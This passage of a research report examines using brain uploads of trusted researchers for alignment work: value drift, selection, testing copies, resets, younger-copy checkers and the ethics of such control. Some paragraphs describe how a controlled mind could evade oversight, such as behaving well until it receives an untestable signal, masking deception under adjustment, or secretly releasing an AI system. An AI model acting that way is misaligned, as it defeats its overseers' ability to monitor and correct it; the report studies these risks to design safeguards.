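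A community of uploads would also develop its own culture. In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson distinguishes songs and tools, which individuals can adopt on their own, from norms and marks of status, which are hard for one person to change alone. Norms therefore improve mainly when cultures with better norms outlast or outgrow others. He thinks modern cultures change their norms quickly but have too little variety and face too little selection for this process to work well. Uploads would start with norms from one of these cultures and change them much faster in calendar time.

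When a commenter on Overcoming Bias compared cultural drift to random genetic drift, Hanson replied that most of it is not statistical fluctuation. This matters for the plan to upload researchers because the values of people in one culture tend to change together. Fifty uploads in a virtual institute would form a single small culture with no rivals. If they came to admire boldness more than caution, each of them would feel pressure to be bold.

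Hanson fears that cultures will stop being good at surviving, which is different from value drift as this report defines it. He expects competition among uploads to help correct this problem. He would also let digital minds change their values about as much as biological people would have if digital minds didn't exist. But the alignment plan needs uploads to stay close to what their originals would endorse, and competition could drive them away from that.

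### Selection

The values of a population of uploads can change even if no individual upload's values do, when owners copy some uploads more often than others. Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010) quotes Hanson's prediction that investors would make trillions of copies of a few dozen suitable people, and then choose among trillions of ways to adjust each one. The most successful uploads would work long hours for wages that barely kept them running, tolerate alien bodies and surroundings, have little interest in children, and accept death. Hanson expected some of this to come from genuine changes in preference, but most of it, at first, from "strong delusory self-control".

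Shulman explains that the competition could be so severe because someone could profit by making another copy of an upload as long as it earned more than its computer cost to rent. Copying would therefore continue until wages fell to the cost of the computer. A group of uploads that was even slightly more productive could then outbid the rest for the computers that uploads need in order to exist.

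Uploads that didn't mind being deleted would have a large advantage. An employer could save one when it was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times. The employer could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods and build the next generation from those that performed best. If some changes to the software raised output but risked insanity or altered values, competition might force everyone to adopt them.

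Selection of this kind can work quickly. Suppose that 1% of uploads have a trait that leads their owners to make 10% more copies of them in each round of copying. Their ratio to the other uploads grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so they are in the majority after 49 rounds. If a round takes one subjective month, that is about four subjective years, or two weeks of calendar time at 100 times normal speed.

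Selection could also favour beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying the person dies. Uploads who believed the person survives would probably be more willing to accept deletion when a copy was available, so their numbers would grow even if they were wrong.

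Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates how much uploads would have to change. An upload could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running, and ordinary property rights and contracts would then mostly be enough. This would still select for people who peacefully accept such terms, but much less strongly than a system that required complete devotion to the group.

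A team of alignment researchers would not have to make money, so it could avoid the worst of this. Its managers would still decide which uploads to copy and which to retire, probably based on their work. They might favour uploads that were quick, confident and uncomplaining over those that kept finding problems. Even if the managers never chose between uploads, those that found the life unbearable would ask to stop, and after a few subjective decades the team would consist of the people who minded it least.

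### How much people's values change

Psychologists measure values by asking people how important they find guiding principles such as equality, obedience or an exciting life. Many researchers used to assume that the answers hardly changed after about age 25.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) tested this in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, using 1,599 Dutch people surveyed over twelve years. They measured how well people's rank relative to each other on each value predicted their later rank, with a correlation of 1 meaning that nobody changed places. The average correlation was 0.53 between successive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. It was only 0.34 in the youngest generation, whose members were about 21 at the start.

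These figures make values look less stable than they are. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) notes that the correlation averages only 0.75 when people answer twice within six weeks. Few people can have rethought their principles in that time, so much of the apparent change must come from passing moods and vague questions. The drop from 0.53 to 0.44 is a better guide to lasting change. If that drop came from small random changes each year, and people differed from one another about as much as before, a rough calculation puts the typical yearly change at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

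Some values also tend to change in the same direction from person to person. Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same Dutch survey. Relative to people's other values, the importance they gave to universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature) rose by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year, while achievement and excitement each fell by 0.015. Obedience, helpfulness and independence showed no clear average change.

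People who share a cause can change together too. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) included a group of highly educated Germans who had supported the peace movement. The average importance they gave to social order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale between their late twenties and mid-forties. They also came to care slightly more about helping others and slightly less about success and power. These changes were modest, and most people would probably welcome some of them, but the activists' shared commitment did not prevent them.

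A shared institution may have larger effects. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years among 244 medical students, while conscientiousness fell by 0.25. This doesn't show that medical school caused the changes. But conscientiousness normally rises through midlife, according to a review of 92 studies cited in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, so something about these students' lives may have lowered theirs.

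The same source reports that people's rankings on personality traits become more stable until late adulthood and then less so. Values follow a roughly similar course. A project might therefore prefer to upload people aged fifty rather than twenty-five, but nobody knows how much of the stability would survive uploading. Some of it may come from an older brain or accumulated experience, which the upload would keep, but some may come from decades in the same job, family and town, which the upload would lose. Earlier studies found that values changed after migration, parenthood, terrorist attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, and becoming software would be a greater upheaval than any of these.

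All this evidence covers much less time than uploads might experience. One of the longest studies, *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016), spans 63 years. It began with teachers' ratings of 1,208 Scottish children, 174 of whom completed the follow-up. No study can measure how centuries of experience affect a person, because nobody has lived that long.

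### Random steps and steady trends

A simple model shows why the kind of change matters more than its size in any one year. Let xₜ be the distance between an upload's position on some value and the original's after t subjective years, measured in standard deviations of the differences between people. Each year the upload takes a random step εₜ, with standard deviation s, and also moves by a fixed amount m:

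xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + m + εₜ

As with errors at many synapses, random changes partly cancel while a steady trend adds up. After t years, random yearly steps of typical size s produce a spread of s√t, and a trend of m per year produces a shift of mt.

If s is 0.1 and m is 0.02, close to the Dutch figures, an upload running at 100 times normal speed has a random spread of 1 and a shift of 2 after one calendar year. The shift alone would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 98th percentile. Averaging 25 uploads with independent steps reduces the random spread to 0.2 but leaves the shift at 2.

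For a single upload, the trend overtakes the random part after (s/m)² years, or 25 years in this example. For the average of 25 uploads, it does so after one year. Averaging would therefore protect a team against random drift, but after the first year the team's main problem would be whatever pushed all its members' values in the same direction.

However, extending human trends over a century is risky. On average, the German activists cared less about pleasure, daring and creativity after ten years, but eight years later they cared as much as they had at the start, so a projection based on the early decline would have been wrong.

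Individual trends are even clearer evidence that straight-line change can't continue for long. Leijen and colleagues' statistical model implies that people's trends differ by roughly 0.05 standard deviations a year. If those trends continued for a century, people's values would spread out by roughly 5 standard deviations, far more than they vary now. Either such trends fade and reverse, or something pulls people's values back.

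To include a pull, suppose that each year an upload loses a fraction k of its distance from a stable centre, which is where the original started:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₜ + m + εₜ

The upload's values then stop spreading out and settle into a fixed range. With the same s and m, the results after 100 subjective years are:

| Yearly pull, k | Spread of one upload | Spread of the average of 25 | Shift from the trend |
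|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Even a weak pull reduces drift a lot, especially over longer periods. After 1,000 years, the random spread of one upload is still 0.50 with a pull of 2%, but 3.2 without one, and the shift from the trend is 1 instead of 20. In the average of 25 uploads, though, that shift remains the larger part of the error in every row of the table.

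Human studies are too short to show whether a weak pull exists. After twelve years, the random spread would be 0.35 without a pull and 0.31 with a pull of 2%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a survey.

The values an upload tends to return to might also change. If people return to their old values because of inherited temperament, an upload would keep returning to the same ones. But if they return because friends and family expect them to, an upload in a new society would drift towards whatever that society expected. All the uploads in one institute would then drift towards the same values, and the stronger the social pressure, the faster they would get there.

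### Telling drift from learning

A change in an upload's values doesn't count as drift if the original person would endorse it when well informed. An uploaded researcher who comes to care more about strangers over a century may have become wiser. Readers of Wyeth's post argued over how often changes in people's values pass this test.

One reader was sure his values had changed in ten years, and expected a fast copy of himself to diverge quickly. Someone defending the post replied that people usually endorse changes in their own values. The reader attributed about 70% of this to tautology, since people naturally approve of the values they have now, 20% to a habit of justifying their own past, and only 10% to changes that the earlier self would have approved of. He added that a four-year-old would want today's adult to spend far more on sweets and toys. The reply was that the four-year-old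 had wanted to play with swords and the adult still did, and that children aren't a fair test because their minds are still developing.

His percentages are guesses, but he was right that the earlier person is the one to ask, because what matters is whether that person would approve. The later person's satisfaction is poor evidence of that. Asking each year's self about the next year's is not enough either, since a person might approve of every small step in a long series and still be appalled by where it ended. If the trend were 0.02 standard deviations a year, no single year's change would be worth objecting to.

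Forethought's report, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes three signs that a mind has drifted after learning something new:

1. The mind's wishes plainly contradict its original values, and those values were clear enough for any sensible listener to see the contradiction.
2. A less informed version of the mind hears a short but faithful summary of what the later version wants, and is confident that it breaks a rule they never wanted broken.
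3. The mind's conclusion depends on something that it agrees should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

Suppose an uploaded researcher promises never to deceive the public, but after forty subjective years favours secretly releasing an AI system for everyone's good. This contradicts the promise, and the researcher's earlier self would probably object to the plan after reading a summary of it. If copies of the researcher reached different verdicts depending on which arguments they heard first, that would be another reason to be suspicious of the change of mind.

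Signs of value drift can be false alarms. A sound conclusion that took decades to reach may seem outrageous in summary, as many ordinary moral views of today would have seemed to most people three centuries ago. An earlier self may reject the conclusion only because it hasn't heard the full reasoning. But explaining it all means putting the earlier self through much of the same experience, which could change its values in the same way.

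These signs can also fail to reveal drift, especially when it is systematic. The order in which copies hear the arguments matters when small accidents send them in different directions. But if loneliness, a simulated body or the institute's customs pushed every copy the same way, the copies would agree whatever the order. And a slow change in emphasis, such as caring a little less each decade about people outside, might never contradict a stated principle or break a rule. Random drift is therefore easier to detect by these signs than a shared trend, even though averaging already removes much of the random drift.

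### Uploads that cannot form memories

Davidad's upload without lasting synaptic change would avoid most of these problems. It could not absorb a new culture or become set in its ways, even over a century of work. Its mood could still vary because its brain activity would continue, and owners could still choose which uploads to copy.

It would also be much less useful for research, which depends on learning new things. Someone uploaded just before a mathematics exam might still do nearly as well as the original, because they had learned the material over the years before.

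Such an upload might not have the original's values. The patients with hippocampal damage made different moral judgements from healthy people. Their injuries destroyed tissue as well as preventing new memories, so an upload with frozen synapses might not resemble them. But its inability to learn would be a copying error, and nobody could assume it was harmless.

Running an upload only briefly lets it learn while giving its values little time to drift. Hanson expects most uploads to be short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Shulman notes that some jobs would take longer to learn. For those, the employer would save a new version once the upload had learned the job, and make the short-lived copies from that version. Each new saved version would contain any drift that had happened by then.

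Davidad's idea of breaking research into small pieces would require uploads without memories to pass written notes to one another. Every upload would start with the original's values, but the notes could still drift as they accumulated. If one upload left a doubt out of a summary, the next would take the conclusion as settled and build on it, and no one on the team would remember the doubt.

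## How to test uploads and limit their drift

A project that relied on uploads would need to check how well it had copied people, and then keep the copies from changing too much while they worked. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard criteria for judging copies among the main problems of brain emulation.

### Starting with animals

The argument over Eon's fruit fly shows why the criteria matter. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), reported "91% behavior accuracy". The model used a map of the connections between neurons, the number of synapses in each connection, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes a neuroscientist who wanted extraordinary evidence, "not just cool visuals". Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, called for agreed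 definitions and measures of success in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

Even a carefully measured 91% would not show that the model copied a particular fly. The fly that supplied the wiring was dead before anyone built the model, so any comparison with living flies used different flies. A model of an average fly could have scored just as well. This matters because uploading trustworthy people is only worthwhile if the result is a copy of those particular people.

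A better test would use memories that the experimenters had created. They could train each of ten flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen by a coin toss, by pairing that smell with an electric shock. Another team would then scan the brains and build the emulations without knowing which smell each fly had learned to avoid. A model of an average fly would do no better than chance. If at least nine of the ten emulations avoided the right smell, luck would be a poor explanation, because guessing does that well only about 1% of the time.

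Testing temperament would take larger animals and more time. Mice differ in how readily they explore an open space, and experimenters could measure each mouse on several days before scanning its brain. The emulation of a bold mouse should also be bold, but a mouse's boldness varies from day to day. If the scores of mice tested twice had a correlation of 0.6, even perfect copies would match their originals with a correlation of only about 0.6, so a result of 0.55 would be excellent.

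Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests to include controlled disturbances. Experimenters could make a mouse hungry, frighten it or give it a drug, and later do the same to its emulation. This might catch faults like altered serotonin receptors. The mice with that alteration had a normal baseline serotonin level and differed from other mice mainly in how they responded to stress.

Researchers could also run animal emulations for many lifetimes. At 100 times normal speed, an emulated mouse would live through twenty subjective years, or about ten mouse lifetimes, in ten weeks. If it became frantic or listless after three lifetimes, that would be a useful warning about human uploads.

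Success with mice would be good evidence about fear, appetite and sociability, which depend on the old brain regions that are hardest to copy. It would be much weaker evidence about honesty or a willingness to give up power, since mice have neither. The data for such tests hardly exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, very few datasets combine an animal's brain activity with the wiring of the same animal, and even the longest recordings cover at most a hundredth of its life.

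### Comparing an upload with its original

The ideal way to test a human upload would be to compare it with the original person, if they were still alive and available. Researchers could ask both the same new questions and follow up on any strange answers. If the upload's views changed, they could also determine whether this was value drift by giving the original the same information and asking for their view.

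Destructive scanning makes all of this impossible. The original is dead before the upload first runs, so researchers have only the answers the original gave beforehand. Before the scan, they must guess which questions will matter, including questions about a way of life nobody has experienced. Afterward, they can't scan the brain again to learn whether an odd trait comes from a torn section. They also can't give the original the same ten years of experience to see whether the original would have changed the same way.

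A newly started upload can stand in for the original in some of these comparisons. It can answer new questions and judge a later version of itself. But it contains every copying error, so its agreement with the later version is evidence against drift, not evidence that the copy was accurate.

People who take a test twice give somewhat different answers, so researchers shouldn't expect an upload to match the original more closely than the original's own answers match each other. Each volunteer should therefore take every test several times, over some months, before the scan. Researchers can then compare the difference between the upload and the original with the differences between those sittings.

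Without this standard, a project could find errors that aren't there. Suppose it selects people who score two standard deviations above average on a test of honesty. Suppose also that scores from two sittings have a correlation of 0.75, like the answers in surveys of values. Part of a very high score is luck, so the same people would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on a second sitting. Perfect uploads would score the same, and uploading would seem to have made them half a standard deviation less honest. The project should therefore set aside the scores it used for selection and compare the uploads' scores with those the originals got in later sittings.

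Other problems are harder to fix. An upload would remember taking the tests and might repeat its old answers, so researchers would need new questions that measure the same thing. The volunteer might also take the last tests during a serious illness, or in the weeks before a procedure that they knew would be fatal.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose that researchers subtract each original's score from the upload's score. The average of these differences is an estimate of the error that the uploads share. Let d be the size of a shared shift, measured in standard deviations of the paired differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, a project needs about

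n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 7.85/d²

pairs of uploads and originals. The average difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the extra 0.84 is the margin that makes this happen four times out of five.

Detecting a shift of 0.2 therefore takes about 196 pairs. Ten pairs can reliably detect only a shift of about 0.9 or more, or closer to 1 after allowing for how poorly ten pairs estimate the spread. A project with fifty uploads could detect a shift of about 0.4. Extra copies of the same person would not help, because together they still count as only one pair.

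These units are smaller than the standard deviations between people that psychologists usually report. If scores from two sittings have a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of their differences is √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71, times the standard deviation between people, so a shift of 0.2 in these units is only 0.14 of a standard deviation between people. Citalopram moved the average volunteer by about half a standard deviation in the experiment with electric shocks. If that test were as reliable as the surveys, fewer than twenty pairs would usually be enough to detect an error of the same size.

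However, a project would want to check many values. With twenty measures, the usual threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if every copy were perfect. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would raise the number of pairs needed to detect a shift of 0.2 from 196 to about 370. A project that uploaded fifty researchers would have far too few pairs, so part of the evidence would have to come from other volunteers or from animals.

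An error in one upload is much harder to detect but does much less harm to a team. The table compares the two cases for fifty uploads and a single test. Errors are given in standard deviations between people, and the correlation between sittings is again 0.75.

| Error | Change in the team's average | Chance of detecting it by comparison with originals |
|---|---|---|
| One upload is off by 1 | 0.02 | 29% |
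| Every upload is off by 0.5 in the same direction | 0.5 | More than 99% |

A project should therefore rely mainly on voting to handle individual errors and on testing to handle shared ones. A search for individual errors would miss most of them and flag some good uploads as faulty.

A fault that affects people in opposite ways can be missing from the average difference. If the upload process made half the uploads bolder and the other half more cautious by the same amount, the average difference would be zero. Researchers would notice only that the uploads differed from the originals by more than the originals' own answers varied. If these errors were typically half a standard deviation, researchers would need something like 150 to 200 people to detect even this extra variation.

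If a test reveals a shared shift, engineers can correct the upload process and rebuild the uploads from the stored images. They should not see all the tests beforehand, because if they can keep adjusting a model until it passes, passing is only weak evidence that they fixed the shift.

### Resets

Tests at the start can't prevent later drift. Forethought lists several ways an institution could keep its values stable even if the minds working for it sometimes changed theirs. The discussion is mostly about newly designed AI systems, though Forethought thinks much of it could apply to uploads. The general idea is to give more power to minds that have hardly changed than to minds that have been acting and learning for a long time.

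The simplest way to limit drift is to reset the upload regularly to a saved state. Computers can store that state almost indefinitely without errors, so after each reset the upload is as close to the original as it was on the first day. In the earlier example of a century's drift with nothing to pull values back, the random spread reached 1 standard deviation and the shift from the trend reached 2. Resetting every subjective year would keep the spread to at most about 0.1 and the shift to at most about 0.02.

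Unlike voting, resets undo both random drift and shared trends. They don't fix any copying errors, and they don't remove what the uploads have put into notes, software and their institute's customs, all of which a fresh copy would have to learn from.

A reset also discards useful learning. Suppose operators reset an upload after every eight-hour day, and each day's notes take ten minutes to read. After 48 days, reading the notes would take the whole day. Better summaries would postpone this, but no summary can replace months of practice in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

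Forethought therefore recommends frequent resets mainly for jobs that need little background. For research, it suggests finding the smallest change that would give a trusted mind the skill it needs, then testing the changed mind thoroughly. In an AI system, that might mean adjusting a small part of a network, but the only known way to give an upload a skill is to have it learn from particular teachers over several years. The project would then have to find out what else had changed in the upload before starting later copies from the trained version.

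### Fresh copies and younger checkers

For important decisions, Forethought would start fresh copies, tell them only what they need to know, and ask what they think. Each copy would receive the evidence in a different order. With four arguments, 24 copies could cover every possible order, but ten arguments have more than 3.6 million orders, so the project would have to choose a sample. If the copies' verdicts depended on the order, nobody should act on them without finding out why. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies, and then discuss their disagreements.

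This procedure avoids most of the drift that comes from long work and exposes conclusions that depend on how the evidence happened to be presented. It doesn't correct flaws that all the briefings share. If long-running uploads choose the evidence, they can leave the same awkward fact out of all 24 briefings, which may lead every copy to the conclusion those uploads wanted. Someone else should therefore choose some of the material, perhaps a fresh copy with access to the full records. Even then, agreement among 24 copies of one person is little more than one person's opinion.

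Another measure would let some uploaded researchers spend years on a problem, but require a copy that had spent far less time on it to approve each new idea or design. Forethought expects the checker only to prevent anything catastrophic, not to judge the merit of every step. For example, a researcher who had come to favour secretly releasing an AI system would have to persuade a younger copy that had never wanted to release one.

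A checker of this sort would be good at noticing plans that break a clear rule, but poor at noticing a slow change of emphasis or a mistake in work too advanced for it to follow. Missing such mistakes is a serious weakness in alignment research, where an AI design could be disastrous for reasons only an expert would see.

If each year's version of an upload is checked only by the previous year's version, large changes can get through in small steps. At least one checker should therefore come from the first saved state. Checking can also change the checker, because anyone who studies an argument closely enough to judge it might be persuaded by it. Forethought suggests using several checkers and, if even a few of them become suspicious, resetting both the checkers and the researcher being checked. It also suggests monitoring selected parts of the researcher's mind for changes in goals, so that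 the checker never has to hear the reasons for them. But nobody knows which parts of a human brain to monitor.

Operators could also test how copies of the researcher behave. Forethought imagines thousands of conversations with copies of one person. Some copies would be under great stress or on simulated drugs, and some would have spent years in an unusual environment. Meanwhile, software trained on the person's brain activity would check for signs of lying. These tests would probably reveal more about one person than anyone has ever known about another.

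However, the tests would cover short situations much better than long ones. To see how a copy behaves after forty subjective years in a certain environment, operators have to run it for that long. Testers also cannot fake some situations, such as a message containing the answer to a calculation too hard for them. An upload that wanted to deceive its operators could behave well until it received such a message.

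Forethought recommends majority votes only for drift that is effectively random. Votes don't correct drift that the uploads share, but they take few resources and let all the uploads keep what they have learned.

Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution with all these measures could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. That is plausible for AI systems designed to be stable and easy to inspect, but more doubtful for uploaded researchers, who have ordinary human brains and need years of learning to be useful. The measures that work best against shared drift also interfere most with that learning.

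### Different people, processes and institutes

Uploading different people makes votes more useful, and a second, separately built upload process helps further because it varies the software too. It also lets researchers compare uploads that two laboratories have built from the same stored images of a brain. They don't need the original person for this test, so they can ask new questions years after that person's death and repeat it as often as they like. If one laboratory's uploads were on average half a standard deviation more willing to take risks than the other's, at least one process would have to be wrong.

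The comparison wouldn't reveal which process was at fault, though a third process might help. It also wouldn't detect a mistake that both laboratories made. Because both uploads would come from the same images, it wouldn't detect damage from preserving and slicing the brain either. A close match between the uploads would therefore be encouraging but far from conclusive.

A similar method could detect the effects of the uploads' surroundings. The project could run copies of the same fifty people in two virtual institutes that never communicated, with different leaders, schedules and simulated landscapes. The two groups would start with identical values, so any difference that developed between their average values would almost certainly come from their circumstances. Changes that happen to any upload, perhaps from loneliness or a very long life, would appear in both institutes and leave no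 difference between them. To detect those changes, the project could ask fresh copies the same questions and compare the answers. Keeping the institutes apart would slow their research, since neither could build on the other's discoveries without also absorbing some of its culture.

### Adjusting an upload's motivation

Bostrom has suggested changing what an emulation wants by giving it the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter of his book, notes that real drugs can already influence people's values and motivation to a limited extent. An engineer could apply a simulated drug more precisely, to one type of receptor in one brain region, and could remove it instantly.

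The safest use would be to correct a known error. If tests showed that a mistake in the serotonin model had made every upload too timid, engineers could adjust the model until the uploads' answers matched those of the originals. They would be trying to restore the originals' values, and they could check the result with tests they hadn't used for the adjustment.

Using the method to improve people would be much riskier. An engineer who used simulated citalopram to make uploads kinder to others might also make them more protective of themselves, as the experiment with electric shocks suggests. Shulman expects most experimental changes to an emulation's software to leave it mentally ill or less intelligent. A project that searched for the few improvements would have to create and discard a great many damaged emulations.

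Adjustment can also hide a problem. Suppose an upload wants to deceive its operators, and they adjust its brain until it stops showing signs of this in tests. The upload may have become honest, or it may have stopped showing only the signs they know how to detect. If the project applied the same adjustment to all its uploads, any mistake in the adjustment would be a new error shared by all of them, so a vote among the uploads could not correct it.

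Each time operators deliberately change what an upload wants, they replace some of the trusted person's values with their own. If they knew how to specify good values precisely enough to install them in a brain, they would have less need for uploads.

### Stability and moral progress

All these measures would preserve bad values just as well as good ones. Shulman describes how a government could fill its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one loyal person, replacing each after a short period of work so that none had time to become disillusioned. It could also assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. The system might uphold a liberal constitution or permanently maintain an appalling dictatorship.

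Even a well-meaning project could preserve its mistakes by keeping its uploads' values stable. Suppose a committee of respected Englishmen had been uploaded in 1700, and fresh copies of those uploads had to approve every change in moral opinion. If a later version had concluded that slavery should be abolished everywhere, a copy from 1700 might well have sincerely rejected the idea as a sign of drift.

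Forethought admits that its measures can suppress changes that come from reflection and learning. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its members away from any argument that reliably changed their minds, and would then never discover whether its principles were incoherent. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical or technological progress altogether.

This is especially difficult for alignment researchers, because they would have to think about what an advanced AI should value, and such thinking can change whoever does it. A reasonable compromise would let some uploads follow troubling arguments wherever they led but give those uploads no power to act. They would report to fresh copies and to biological people, who could take as long as they liked to decide. An idea that sounded outrageous at first would be delayed rather than forbidden. The delay might be hard to accept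 if a rival laboratory were about to finish its next system.

### What the uploads are owed

Forethought notes that some of these measures would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, but sets those problems aside. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) examines these problems through the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds in 2080 by averaging scans of thousands of people.

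The company stages false escapes to see what Emma will do with her freedom. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It subjects her to betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive them, and returns her to an earlier state whenever she gets tired. She is most productive at office work when she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday. The testing and adjustment take about 10 million subjective years, and the company then spends another 10 billion subjective years on copies of her before it releases her fully.

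Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways: by creating her for such a purpose, destroying versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They argue that a company could easily commit each of these wrongs while trying to make an emulation safe, and that it would have to avoid or justify every one. They don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten.

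Bradley and Saad also reject several excuses the company might give. It couldn't call the deletions self-defence, because it knowingly created the danger itself. Giving Emma a great deal of pleasure in compensation wouldn't cancel the wrong, least of all when a different copy receives the pleasure. Nor could the company argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, because if every company reasoned like that, they would together create the race that each of them feared. Doubting that Emma is conscious wouldn't excuse the company either. They think it would need a justification even if there were only a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human being's, given how many copies there are and how long they live.

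Researchers could consent before being uploaded, which would give them an important advantage over Emma. She never agreed to anything, and the company cannot get her consent to the process that shapes what she will consent to. A researcher could read the whole plan before the scan, agree to resets and staged emergencies, and set limits. The upload would remember having agreed. This seems more acceptable, just as a drug trial is more acceptable when its volunteers know that some of them will receive a placebo.

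Consent does not settle everything, because the person who agrees to the resets is not the version that each reset ends. If operators reset fifty uploads after every subjective day for a century, they end about 1.8 million versions of them. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, this is no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before. That is easier to accept for a day than for a year in which someone made friends and changed their mind. Resetting less often would end fewer versions, but each would lose more. The project could store the old versions instead of deleting them, but Bradley and Saad ask what would guarantee that nobody destroyed them later.

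Mistreatment could also make uploads less reliable. An upload that knows its operators often lie to it has good reason to distrust them, and might ignore a real emergency because it looked like another test. Someone who cares about people would presumably care about other copies too, so a project that chose its volunteers for their conscience should expect some of them to object to the mistreatment of other copies.

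In ordinary medical research, volunteers can withdraw whenever they like. An upload that asked to stop might be allowed to, but a reset would bring back a version that had never asked. That version would agree to continue, because it would remember accepting the plan but not living as an upload. For the right to withdraw to mean anything, the project would have to tell each fresh copy what earlier copies had asked for, even if some then refused to work.

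## How large a value error the outcome can absorb

Careful testing and frequent resets would still leave uploads with some error in their values. The harm would depend on the kind of error and on how much power the uploads had.

### The claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. People who worry about AI often draw the broader lesson that if two agents have slightly different values and one pursues its own as hard as it can, the other will find the resulting world nearly worthless.

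How strongly a value is pursued matters because people who disagree about what makes a life good can usually agree on how to improve one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of philosophers who think only pleasant experience counts towards wellbeing and others who think knowledge and friendship count too. Today both groups would recommend money, education and medicine. But a civilisation that could design minds from scratch might satisfy the first group with machines that felt bliss and did nothing else, which the second group would see as the loss of almost everything. If an upload's idea of wellbeing had shifted slightly towards pleasure, nobody would notice while it was choosing between schools and clinics.

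*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, accepts that small changes in values usually have small effects, but its exception is a minus sign placed in front of a description of someone's values. The sign barely changes the description, yet an AI that pursued the result would produce the worst world it could. This error is a greater danger for an AI with a written goal than for an upload, since no single part of a brain could reverse all of a person's preferences at once.

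A simple inequality shows when small errors are safe. Let U be the value that the original places on an outcome and V the value that the upload places on it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the original would choose outcome p and the upload chooses outcome q, then

U(q) ≥ V(q) − ε ≥ V(p) − ε ≥ U(p) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the upload likes q at least as much as p, so by the original's standards the upload's choice is worse by at most 2ε, however powerful the upload is.

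However, U and V must be close for every outcome the upload could bring about, including worlds nobody has seen. Tests mostly cover ordinary situations, and a powerful upload could create situations far outside that range. U and V may be close for schools and clinics but very far apart for the bliss machines.

### Two goods and one unit of resources

Suppose that an upload has one unit of resources to divide between two goods, perhaps happiness and freedom, and gives x to the first and y to the second. Let the original's values be

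√x + √y

More of either good is always better, but each addition matters less than the one before. The best choice is an even split, which is worth √2, or about 1.41.

Now suppose the upload weights the goods 1.2 to 0.8, so it maximises 1.2√x + 0.8√y. The maximum is where a little more of either good would add the same amount, which happens when √x and √y are in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8. The upload therefore gives 69% of the resources to the first good and 31% to the second. By the original's values, this split is worth 1.39, or 98% of the best possible. An upload that ignores the second good still achieves 71% of the best possible.

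With weights a and b, the upload achieves this fraction of the best result:

(a + b)/√(2(a² + b²))

This is the cosine of the angle between the upload's pair of weights and the original's, with each pair drawn as an arrow. A cosine falls slowly as the angle grows from zero, so small errors reduce the outcome's value very little, and doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. Weights of 1.4 and 0.6 are twice as far from equal as 1.2 and 0.8, and they achieve 93%.

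The cosine rule also works for more than two goods, as long as no weight becomes negative. Suppose an upload's error is half as long as the arrow for the original's values and perpendicular to it, as random errors in many dimensions nearly are. The upload then achieves 89% of the best result. Averaging the weights of a hundred such uploads would raise this to 99.9% if their errors were independent, and to 97% if the errors had a correlation of 0.2. Correlation between errors therefore makes little difference when the values tolerate error this well.

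The original's values might instead be

√(xy)

so that happiness is worth nothing without some freedom, and freedom is worth nothing without some happiness. An even split is still best, but neglecting one good is now far more costly:

| Resources given to the two goods | Share of the best result if values are √x + √y | Share of the best result if values are √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 100% | 100% |
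| 69% and 31% | 98% | 92% |
| 90% and 10% | 89% | 60% |
| 99% and 1% | 77% | 20% |
| 100% and 0% | 71% | 0% |

A moderately wrong balance among goods reduces value only a little under either formula. Leaving out a good removes 29% of the value under one formula and all of it under the other. A project therefore needs to know what kind of error its uploads have as well as how large it is.

Slightly wrong settings across the whole brain, like a small excess of serotonin, seem more likely to change the balance between an upload's values than to remove a value. Losing a small group of cells that produces a particular feeling might remove one. Slow drift would change the balance first, but if it continued in one direction for long enough, the upload could eventually stop caring about something altogether.

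### Neglected goods and multiplied flaws

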